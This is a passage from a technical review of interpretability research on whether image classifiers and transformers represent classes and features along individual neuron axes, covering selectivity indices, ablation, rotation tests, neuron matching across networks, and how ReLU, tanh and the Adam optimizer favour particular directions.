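Morcos and colleagues used class means and also found that selectivity increased with depth, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Batch normalisation*, which rescales each neuron's inputs during training, made the neurons substantially less selective. It also increased the information their outputs carried about the class, according to a measure that also counts information about several classes at once. One would expect both changes if batch normalisation moved the network towards a combination code, but the two measures can't establish that it did.

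Leavitt and Morcos report average selectivity for whole networks. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the image, and they treated the average over all positions as the output of one neuron. The mean selectivity index was 0.22 for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 for a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Random variation between class means could produce both values if its standard deviation were about 31% of the average level in the ResNet20 and about 39% in the ResNet18. These averages therefore don't show that neurons respond to classes more selectively than random directions would.

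Their networks also show that high selectivity doesn't require sparse activations. When they trained networks to be more selective, most neurons were still active for at least 80% of the images, even at a setting that clearly reduced accuracy. These neurons just responded more strongly to one class.

Gale and colleagues found much higher values in AlexNet. In its last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they examined had a selectivity above 0.9. But with a thousand classes, even a neuron shared equally by 50 of them would score that high. Only 14 of the neurons passed a stricter test, which required more than 90% of the 60 images that activated the neuron most strongly to belong to the same class. No neuron in any of the three layers they examined was localist. The closest was a neuron for monarch butterflies, but only 8% of the monarch images activated it more strongly than every image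 from the other classes.

A heat map of average outputs doesn't show how many images activate a neuron. One example is the AlexNet neuron that failed to respond to 72 of the monarch photographs. Its average output was 39.2 for monarchs and, judging by its selectivity of 0.92, about 1.6 for all other images, so its column in a heat map would be dark except for one bright cell. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarchs. But it was also active for about 120,000 images of other things, which made up 99% of the images that activated it.

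That percentage is partly due to how rare monarchs are. They make up 0.17% of the images, so even a neuron that was active for every monarch and for only 1% of the other images would be active mostly for images of other things. Gale and colleagues conclude that this neuron responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. That feature would then explain why the neuron's mean activation is high for monarchs.

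They also tested whether labels based on class means match the labels people give neurons. They generated images designed to activate each neuron strongly and asked volunteers whether the images showed a common object. In the first fully connected layer, at least 80% of the volunteers saw an object for only 3% of the neurons. For those neurons, the object matched the class with the highest mean in 19% of cases. In the output layer, where each neuron stands for one class by design, it matched in 95% of cases.

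Classes don't necessarily have equal numbers of neurons either. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Trousers were the preferred class of more than twice as many neurons as pullovers were. The neurons most selective for a class also differed from those most active for an example of it. A neuron can have a high selectivity index for a class but a small mean activation for that class, in which case it contributes little to the direction of the class mean.

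### Removing selective neurons

A selective neuron might still have little influence on how the network classifies images. Researchers test this by *ablating* neurons, which means fixing a neuron's output at a constant value. Morcos and colleagues used zero. Fixing the output at the neuron's average harmed performance more in their convolutional networks, plausibly because a neuron that usually outputs zero rarely outputs its average.

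Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared the change in the loss on test images with each neuron's selectivity. On MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had little effect when removed. On CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity was unrelated to importance. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be a misleading way to understand a network.

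Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured the accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 types of scene. They removed a neuron by setting its weights and bias to zero.

One neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing any single neuron in that layer changed overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the neurons, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

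Picking out the worst-affected class carries a similar risk to sorting a heat map, because the largest of 365 changes will be sizeable even if all are random. Suppose an ablation changed the result for a random 5% of images, with as many corrections as new errors. With 200 test images per class, each class's accuracy would vary by about 1.6 points, and the worst of the 365 classes would lose nearly 5 points. Drops of 10 to 50 points are much larger than that. Zhou and colleagues also found smaller maximum drops when they removed random directions instead of neurons.

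The two sets of results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over the classes. Removing a neuron that matters to only one class can't lower that average much, however important the neuron is for that class. A drop of 50 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points, while removing a less selective neuron lowers it by 0.55 points if 100 classes each lose 2 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective neurons tended to reduce overall accuracy less but reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

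Still, a neuron's selectivity only partly predicts which class is harmed most when the neuron is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes, using three networks for training and two others for testing. It was right for 38% of the neurons, compared with the 0.3% expected by guessing. Meyes and colleagues also found that the neurons with the most selective effects on a class were not the ones with the most selective activity.

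Beds and waterfalls are features of scenes, so these ablations are better evidence about features than about class means. The bed neuron contributes to both the youth hostel and bedroom classes, which again resembles a combination code. Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons from the fifth layer one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a chosen class. After five removals, accuracy for that class had fallen by about 28 points on average, and after ten by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. So a class can depend heavily on about ten of the layer's 256 neurons, although this doesn't show that its class mean is concentrated on them.

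The result also depends on how the network is trained. *Dropout* switches off random neurons during training, which discourages a network from relying on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the fifth layer, the maximum drops became much smaller in that layer but grew in the fourth.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos point out two weaknesses of ablation. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one of them has little effect even when the information is essential. In a group code with 50 equally active neurons per class and equal readout weights, removing one neuron lowers the score for its class by 2%. Ablation also tests a network that has already learned to rely on the neuron, so it can't show whether the network needed a selective neuron to begin with.

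They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding the term −α·S to the usual cross-entropy loss. S is the selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers. A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and dataset | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
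| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 10 | About 1% lower |

Rewarding selectivity had the opposite effect. In the ResNet18, even the smallest positive α tested lowered accuracy significantly, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%. These networks can therefore classify well with neurons that are much less selective than those they normally develop. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who showed that ordinary networks rely on particular neurons for particular classes, because a network may use selective neurons without needing them.

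The penalty applies only to individual neurons, so a network could reduce it by rotating its class means away from the neuron axes. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that made its coordinates as selective as possible. Averaged over all layers, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks lost some selectivity rather than only moving it to other directions. But in the last two convolutional layers, the maximum barely changed with the strength of the penalty. If the neurons in those layers became less selective, as neurons did on average across the network, their selectivity must have moved to other directions. Those layers are the closest to the readout, where researchers usually measure class means.

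## Tests that compare neurons with rotated directions

If a network's neuron axes are special, a random rotation of its activations should make something measurably worse. Finding a neuron that responds to lamps doesn't show that the axes are special, because a random direction in the same layer might respond to something just as recognisable.

Researchers have tested whether a rotation makes the directions harder for people to interpret, makes the network less accurate, or stops its coordinates from resembling the neurons of other trained networks. One of these effects can occur without the others. If the next layer undoes the rotation, accuracy stays the same even if the directions become much harder to interpret. Two networks can also both depend on their neuron axes while using quite different neurons. The experiments below concern single activation vectors or features. None measured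 the angle between class means and neuron axes, so they provide only indirect evidence about class means.

### Top images for neurons and for random directions

People often label a neuron by finding what the images that activate it most have in common. Szegedy and colleagues (2014), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, pointed out that this practice assumes the neurons form a distinguished basis. They applied the same procedure to random directions, picking for each direction v the held-out images with the largest v·h, where h is the activation vector. In classifiers for MNIST and ImageNet, these images seemed to have as much in common as the top images of single neurons. They judged this by eye and did not score either set.

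*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* raises the objection that people are very good at finding a meaning that links random objects, even the words in a random list. This objection equally weakens the result for random directions and the labels that people had given to neurons.

Random directions can also look meaningful because of neural collapse. In a fully collapsed layer, all images of a class have the same activation vector, so the top images for almost any direction belong to a single class. In the first example, the class means are (6, 0, 0, 0) for cat, (3, 3, 3, 3) for dog and (0, 0, 3, 3) for truck. The arbitrary direction (0.1, 0.7, −0.5, 0.5) gives 0.6 for cats, 2.4 for dogs and 0 for trucks, so its top images are all dogs. Real layers collapse only partly, especially on held-out images. But wherever class means are far apart compared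 with the spread within classes, top images will make even random directions look class-selective, so we can't use them to tell whether the class means lie along neurons.

### Counting concept detectors before and after a rotation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron in a convolutional layer, they found the level that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions M with the pixels L that carry a given label:

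IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

A neuron counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because an overlap of about 8% is enough when M and L are equally large. But it excludes very common concepts. If M covers 0.5% of the pixels, its IoU with a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them can't reach 0.04.

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels with human raters. In the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people could interpret 194 of the 256 neurons. For these neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few concepts that fit the simple patterns those neurons detect.

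Then they multiplied the activation vectors of the fifth layer by a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they applied only part of the rotation, larger rotations caused larger drops. This is inconsistent with the idea that recognisable concepts appear equally in most directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, reports a significant drop in both networks tested. For most concepts, the best single neuron also matched the concept better than the best rotated coordinate.

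A calculation shows how random directions can pass Szegedy and colleagues' test and fail this one. Suppose one of the 256 neurons outputs five standard deviations more wherever there is a lamp, no other neuron responds to lamps, and the neurons otherwise vary independently by equal amounts. Each rotated coordinate mixes all 256 neurons, typically with weights of around 1/16. Even the coordinate with the largest weight on the lamp neuron, about 0.18, rises by only 0.9 standard deviations at a lamp. If its values are roughly Gaussian, about 4.5% of lamp positions are in its top 0.5%. If lamps occupy 0.5% of all positions, its IoU is 0.02, so it isn't a lamp detector. But lamps make up about a fifth of its highest one in a million positions. The pattern is therefore much clearer in the very top images than in a score over the whole dataset.

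The 80% figure counts different concepts, so it would fall if many rotated coordinates detected the same concept, and it misses anything that Broden doesn't label. Random rotations also test only whether neurons match concepts better than random directions do. On the data used for fitting, a combination of neurons fitted to a concept does at least as well as the best single neuron, because the fit can give all the other neurons zero weight. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several neurons.

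### From concept detectors to class means

The classes in Bau and colleagues' scene network were places such as kitchens and living rooms, while the detectors that became more common in its fifth layer were for objects and parts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes such neurons as breaking down the recognition of a scene class into visual concepts that matter for it. Suppose that, averaged over bedrooms, a bed neuron has an activation of 5, a lamp neuron 4, a pillow neuron 3, and all others zero. Each of these three neurons is easy to interpret, and a rotation would make them harder to interpret. The class mean still has a cosine of only 0.71 with its nearest neuron axis. A layer can therefore pass the interpretability test without having a neuron for any class.

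Class directions remain after a rotation that removes most of the detectors, because the rotated class means are as easy to tell apart as before.

In an AlexNet, two fully connected hidden layers come between the fifth convolutional layer and the readout. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in such layers tend to respond to a mixture of concepts, such as yellow dogs and bathtubs, while each output neuron stands for a single class, such as "ostrich". So a large drop in the fifth layer doesn't imply that class means align with neurons two layers later.

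### Rotations that later layers can't undo

Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's output, which left accuracy unchanged because the next layer can undo the rotation. In the retraining experiment described at the start, Brown and colleagues rotated the pre-activations instead. They used a small convolutional network, Myrtle-CNN, which classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They rotated and froze the first layer, retrained all the others, then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network.

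Retraining couldn't make up for the rotations, and the error grew with each layer. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also increased the error, with larger increases for deeper layers. Freezing layers with random, untrained weights increased the error by a similar amount.

Before the ReLU acts, the rotated layer in that last comparison still contains everything the trained layer had extracted from the images. Yet the later layers performed little better with it than with untrained features. In this network, most of the benefit of training a layer seems to have depended on how its features were oriented relative to the neurons.

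Although most bases work badly, many different ones work well, and Brown and colleagues don't conclude that there is one correct basis. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different random starts and matched the neurons between them to maximize the total covariance of their activations. The resulting correlation was far below 1, the value expected if both networks had the same neurons, possibly in a different order. It stayed nearly constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and for all but the narrowest networks it was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks.

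The basis a network ends up with seems to depend partly on its early layers. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another and trained only the remaining layers from scratch, the neurons of the two networks became significantly more correlated. This held for both a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer.

Rotating the pre-activations preserves the angles between class means, so the loss of accuracy shows that these angles don't determine how well the next layers can use the means. But the rotation would disrupt a code that represents classes with combinations of neurons as much as one that uses single neurons, since both depend on which entries the ReLU sets to zero. None of this applies after the last ReLU, where the readout weights can compensate for any rotation.

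### Matching neurons across networks

Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams reached a more favourable conclusion about shared axes in *Soft Matching Distance*. They showed the same images to two networks and calculated the correlation r_ij between the responses of neuron i in one and neuron j in the other. Their score is

s = max Σ P_ij r_ij,

where the matrix P determines how strongly to match each pair. If the networks have N_x and N_y neurons, each row of P must add up to 1/N_x and each column to 1/N_y. With equally many neurons, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

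The constraint on columns prevents a large network from perfectly matching every smaller network whose neurons it copies. Suppose X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z has six neurons that copy all of them. If each neuron in X and Y were matched to its most similar neuron in Z, both networks would match Z perfectly. With the constraint, the soft matching score is 0.5 for each, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in X and the other half have none in Y.

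Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations from the standard basis to a random one and recalculated the score at each step. The score fell steadily when they compared two ResNet20 networks with different starting weights, a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This happened in both early and late convolutional layers. They conclude that networks converge on similar, though not identical, neuron axes.

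This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' results, because the two groups used different baselines. Neurons in two trained networks can match each other better than rotated directions do and still be less correlated than neurons in two untrained networks. The untrained baseline could be high, for example, because all the neurons respond to a few simple properties of the image.

A shared property could also explain part of the drop under rotation. Suppose every neuron in both networks responds to image contrast, which accounts for half of each neuron's variance, and the other half is unrelated across neurons. Any neuron in one network then has a correlation of 0.5 with any neuron in the other, so s is 0.5. After a random rotation of one network, about half of its coordinates respond to contrast with a negative sign, and the average correlation falls to about zero. The score therefore drops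 steeply even though no neuron has a specific counterpart in the other network. Comparing the best pairing with a random pairing would reveal this, because both would score 0.5.

If neurons in the two networks match individually, they have similar average responses to each class, so the networks' class means have similar entries after the neurons are reordered. Any of the four codes could produce this. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is evidence against one neuron per class as the explanation, because the two datasets have different classes. The matched neurons more likely share features that are useful for both datasets.

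### Comparisons with brains

*Soft Matching Distance* also compares four ImageNet classifiers with brain scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 images three times. When Khosla and Williams used linear regression to predict the brain responses, the combinations of models and brain regions scored similarly, but soft matching revealed differences between them. Convolutional networks resembled the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition, more closely than transformers did, and all the classifiers resembled that stream more than two other visual streams. The axes in the brain data are voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, so these results aren't evidence about single biological neurons.

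*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that representational axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks. It also reports that these axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes.

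In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether sharing another network's axes helps performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each, with an added loss term that either increased or decreased one layer's soft matching with a reference network. Whichever layer was used, the networks trained to match the reference were significantly more accurate than those trained not to, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

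This test doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. Soft matching also depends on which features a layer represents, so a network can lower its score by losing the reference network's useful features, not just by rotating them. Networks rewarded for matching get extra guidance from a network that has already learned the task. A cleaner test would change the axes while holding a rotation-invariant measure of similarity constant.

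### When linear agreement forces neurons to match

These comparisons don't explain why separately trained networks would share axes. Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical argument. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if a one-to-one affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns the pre-activations of network A into those of network B for every input. The layers are *strongly aligned* if this map only pairs up neurons and rescales them. Under their theorem, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, at least for the neuron axes that the task uses.

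We can see why with two neurons. Suppose network A has pre-activations z₁ and z₂. After the ReLU, the next layer's values change slope wherever z₁ or z₂ crosses zero, so a graph of those values over the plane has creases along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. If network B has the same pre-activations rotated by 45 degrees, its creases lie along z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ − z₂ = 0. An affine map can stretch or tilt the graph but can't move a crease, so the next layers of A and B can't be weakly aligned. Weak alignment requires the creases to coincide, which means that each neuron in A must have a partner in B whose pre-activation crosses zero on exactly the same inputs.

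The theorem guarantees a match for at least a fraction m/d of A's neurons, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the fewest neuron axes a network of this architecture could use and still solve the task equally well. If a layer has 512 neurons and the task needs 128, at least a quarter of the layer's neurons have a match.

Nobody has measured m for a real image classifier. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that m/d is often moderate or high, because layer widths are modest relative to task difficulty and because larger models keep improving. That is plausible for ImageNet, but less so for very wide networks on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of neurons without making the task harder halves the guarantee.

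Exact weak alignment is also an idealisation. Yamins and Nayebi cite measurements by Thobani and colleagues, in which AlexNet-like networks with different starting weights were close to linear agreement before each nonlinearity and much further from it afterwards. This is encouraging, since the theorem concerns activity before the nonlinearity. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a weaker version for approximate agreement, which subtracts an error term from m/d. But that term depends on a constant they haven't calculated for any architecture, so we can't tell whether the measured agreement guarantees many matches or none.

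The low correlations that Brown and colleagues found therefore don't refute the theorem. Their networks may have had many more neurons than CIFAR-10 requires, or their layers may have been too far from linear agreement. The theorem also doesn't yet predict how well the neurons of any particular pair of networks will match.

A further theorem is meant to explain why the layers would agree linearly to begin with. It assumes agreement only at the final layer and works backwards, matching neurons layer by layer. It requires *minimality*, roughly that no neuron's function is redundant, and it can fail for a set of weights that has zero volume. Random weights would almost never be in that set, but trained weights aren't random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce these exceptions.

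The approximate version of this result is fragile in deep networks because it depends on a bound L on how much larger the mismatch in one layer can be than the mismatch in the next. Suppose the final mismatch is 0.05 and the layer of interest, five steps earlier, has 512 neurons. The theorem guarantees that at least half of the neurons match with an accuracy of 0.9 if L is 2 at every step, but it gives no guarantee if L is 3.

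Neural collapse makes large values of L likely. As a network collapses, its layers shrink the variation among images of the same class. Two networks can then differ substantially in how they represent this variation in one layer and hardly at all in the next, which is what a large L means. The training that produces regular class means may therefore weaken the argument for matching neurons.

Even where the theorems hold, they compare two networks, not class means with neuron axes, so two networks with the same combination code count as strongly aligned. The definition of strong alignment treats duplicate neurons as one axis, so it doesn't distinguish a single neuron for cats from fifty identical ones. For ReLU layers, it also allows negative rescaling, so a neuron that fires only for cats can match one that fires for everything else.

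The theorem also doesn't imply that neurons match if the pre-activations themselves have collapsed completely. With ten classes, the training images then produce only ten distinct vectors in the last hidden layer and ten lists of scores. An affine map can send almost any ten points in 512 dimensions to any other ten, so two such networks are weakly aligned at both layers, whatever their neurons respond to. Their neurons needn't match, because ten isolated points can't reveal a crease.

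## Why activation functions and optimizers favour some directions

The rotation experiments suggest that neuron axes matter in trained networks, but they don't explain why. One possible cause is the activation function, which usually acts on each neuron separately. Another is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, because the most popular optimizers scale each weight's update separately. The evidence on both concerns features, weights or single activation vectors, mostly in small autoencoders and language models, and doesn't include direct measurements of class means.

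### When a task needs the ReLU

According to Elhage and colleagues, an activation function or a penalty on absolute values can create a privileged basis. Their clearest example is a small network trained to output the absolute value of each input feature. A ReLU network can compute this as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature. In the trained network, which had three features and six neurons, each feature had its own pair of neurons.

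A rotated version could not do the task. Rotating the four neurons for two features by 45 degrees would make them compute the ReLU of ±(x₁ + x₂) and ±(x₁ − x₂). Any weighted sum of these four outputs has the same total over the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as over (0, 1) and (0, −1). But |x₁| adds up to 2 over the first pair and 0 over the second, so no readout weights can produce |x₁| from these outputs.

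Elhage and colleagues warn that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee alignment, and their own networks show two ways alignment can fail. When they gave the absolute-value network 100 rarely active features and only 40 neurons, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others. Another network only had to reproduce its inputs, so the hidden ReLU wasn't useful. If the hidden neurons had biases, training made all the biases positive. This kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing, so the layer behaved as if it were linear.

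Without those biases, each feature in a network with ten features and five neurons typically had its own neuron or set of neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so features may align less clearly with neurons in an ordinary training run. They also chose the features themselves. A class that combines several such features would still have a mean spread over several neurons.

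### How the Spotlight Resonance Method works

To find out whether activation vectors gather around particular directions, George Bird devised *The Spotlight Resonance Method*. It sweeps a cone through activation space and counts the vectors inside:

1. Choose directions b₁, …, b_m of length 1, such as those along which the activation function acts.
2. Take two of them, b_α and b_β, which span a plane. Point the cone along b_α and turn it through a full circle in that plane. After a turn by the angle θ, it points along R_αβ(θ)b_α, where R_αβ(θ) is the rotation matrix.
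3. At each angle, calculate the fraction of activation vectors in the cone:

   f(θ) = |{h ∈ D : ĥ · R_αβ(θ)b_α ≥ ε}| / |D|

D is the set of activation vectors, ĥ is h rescaled to length 1, and ε is the cosine of the angle between the cone's centre and its edge. The next step is to repeat this for every pair of directions and average the curves.

If the vectors cluster around the chosen directions, f rises when the cone points along one of them. Peaks halfway between the directions mean the vectors avoid those directions. A flat curve suggests the vectors have no relation to the directions, but at a high threshold it can also occur because the vectors lie too far from the plane for the cone to contain them. In the first example in this report, the cone would contain the cat mean (6, 0, 0, 0) when it pointed along neuron 1, and the truck mean (0, 0, 3, 3) when it pointed halfway between neurons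 3 and 4. The dog mean (3, 3, 3, 3) has a cosine of at most 0.71 with any direction in a plane of two neuron axes, so with ε = 0.9 the cone would never contain it.

A vector spread evenly over q neurons has a cosine of at most √(2/q) with a plane spanned by two neuron axes. A threshold of 0.9 therefore misses vectors spread evenly over three or more neurons. The method detects a one-neuron code well, but it can miss the larger groups of neurons that non-negative activations make likely.

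### Activations that followed the tanh

For the main experiment, Bird trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on MNIST digits. The compressed layer had 24 neurons. A standard network would apply tanh to each neuron's value. Bird instead applied it along 48 directions that generally didn't coincide with the neuron axes:

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(max(0, x · bᵢ)) bᵢ

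The 48 directions are the positive and negative directions of 24 perpendicular axes, so this is an ordinary tanh layer in a rotated basis. If activations gather around neuron axes for a reason unrelated to the activation function, the imposed directions should not affect where they gather.

Bird removed other likely sources of a preferred basis. The network had no activation function before the compressed layer, so the tanh couldn't directly shape the measured vectors. He drew the initial weights from a normal distribution, used gradient descent with momentum, and left out regularisation and normalisation.

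With ε = 0.9, the cone reaches 26 degrees from its centre. Before training, it contained almost no activation vectors at any angle. After training, the curves for unseen digits had clear peaks at the imposed directions. Bird also compared the imposed directions, random directions and the neuron axes in a network with 10 neurons and 20 imposed directions. Only the imposed directions produced regular peaks, though the neuron axes produced one small bump. Chance can't explain the main result, since a random direction in 24 dimensions has about a one in two billion probability of falling inside such a cone.

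The height of the peaks limits how relevant this is to class means. In some planes the curve reached about 90% of the test images, and in many others it stayed near zero. The ten digits are about equally common, so a cone with 90% of the images must contain most of the images of at least eight digits. If all the activation vectors of a class are in the cone, their average is too. Many digits could therefore have class means close to the same imposed direction, which would do little to distinguish one digit from another. Bird's method uses uncentred vectors, so it doesn't remove this shared component.

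Bird looked at classes separately in a larger autoencoder for CIFAR-10. He subtracted the fraction of vectors in the opposite cone, lowered ε to 0.75, and chose three imposed directions by hand.

| Classes at the positive end | Classes at the negative end | Bird's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs, horses, trucks, deer, dogs | Ships, aeroplanes | Woodland as opposed to sky and water |
| Trucks, cars, aeroplanes, ships | Dogs, cats | Vehicles, metal or grey as opposed to pets at home |
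| Dogs, frogs, cats, deer | Aeroplanes, trucks | Round shapes such as eyes |

Bird calls these "grandmother neurons", treating each imposed direction as a neuron. But each responds to several related classes, so they look more like parts of a combination code. He also found several near-duplicates of the first direction and other directions whose response didn't vary by class. The interpretations are subjective, as he says.

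Activations were also sometimes sparse near the imposed directions. With 25 evenly spaced directions in 24 dimensions, this happened in the small autoencoders, while in the large ones the activations clustered around those directions. Bird suggests that keeping activations away from the axes might leave room for more distinct representations. A layer with 24 perpendicular axes has 48 axis directions, counting both signs, but about 16.8 million diagonal directions that are equally far from every axis.

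These were small autoencoders trained to reconstruct images. Bird avoided classification because one-hot labels might themselves favour some directions, although they don't in Massion and colleagues' theoretical model.

The method also left open whether activations would have clustered without any special directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that treats all directions alike:

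f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

Ordinary tanh and the symmetric version both turn the input (1.41, 0) into (0.89, 0). For (1, 1), an equally long input, ordinary tanh gives an output of length 1.08, while the symmetric version still gives 0.89. In otherwise similar autoencoders, representations tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay continuous with the symmetric version. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to higher reconstruction error. The comparison is evidence that the activation function helps cause the clusters, although these autoencoders were again trained without class labels.

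### Large coordinates where theory predicts none

In trained transformer language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than the rest. This is unexpected because no activation function acts on the stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a linear map, so one could rotate the stream and compensate in those maps. A feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

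Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated this in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They called a value an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. For a measure without a threshold, they used *kurtosis*, which shows how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They calculated it over the coordinates of one token's activation vector (a token is a word or part of a word) and averaged over many tokens. If the coordinates average roughly zero, then

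kurtosis = d Σᵢ xᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ xᵢ²)²,

which is d divided by the participation ratio. A random direction has a kurtosis of 3, matching the participation ratio of d/3 given earlier. Many papers report *excess kurtosis*, which subtracts 3 so that the chance level is zero.

The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah randomly rotated the activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. They then tested the likely causes of the high kurtosis.

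*Layer normalisation* rescales activation vectors to keep their size stable. The standard version subtracts the average coordinate and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and both steps depend on the basis. A model that instead used a version with a single learned factor and no subtraction performed equally well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Transformers don't need special axes in the residual stream to work well. Models trained with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream learned as well as the original. Rotating all the relevant weights of a trained model also barely changed its loss, which is evidence against another suggestion, that limited numerical precision favours keeping large and small values in separate coordinates.

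The trained-in rotations also helped locate the cause of the outliers. When every layer of a model used the same rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the vectors had heavy tails again when rotated back into the basis in which the layers compute. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost disappeared. The outliers therefore seem to arise in a basis that many layers share and in which the model stores its weights. The optimizer, *Adam*, scales the update to each stored weight separately. The researchers provisionally blamed Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the basis, but they allowed for an undiscovered cause.

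### Adam in two coordinate systems

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Apart from small corrections, it changes the weight by −η·m/√v, where η is the step size.

Suppose weight 1 always has a gradient of 0.01 and the gradient of weight 2 alternates between 1 and −1. Ordinary gradient descent moves weight 1 by 0.01η per step, and the changes to weight 2 cancel out. With Adam, weight 1 has m = 0.01 and √v = 0.01, so it moves by the full η. Weight 2 has m close to zero and √v = 1, so it barely moves.

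If we describe the same two weights in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate receives half of the squared noise. Its gradient is then about 0.71 or −0.71, and its mean has a magnitude of 0.007. Adam divides 0.007 by 0.71 and moves each coordinate by 0.01η per step. The combined movement is 0.014η in the same direction as before, about 70 times slower than Adam moved without the rotation. Gradient descent moves by 0.01η with or without the rotation.

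So under Adam, a weak but steady gradient has much more effect when it is the only signal on a weight than when it is mixed with noise across several weights. This might lead features to align with separate coordinates. But the example only proves that Adam depends on the basis, and it doesn't explain why trained models develop a few huge coordinates.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to the fact that it squares each entry of the gradient separately. Squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). Adam commutes only with reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, commutes with every rotation, and so does a modified Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights.

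Singh tested this inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Singh trained two copies of a model that initially computed the same function, but one had rotated weights in each head. With gradient descent or the shared-scale Adam, the copies stayed effectively identical. With ordinary Adam, they diverged at the first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights, which determine what a head attends to, differed by 56%.

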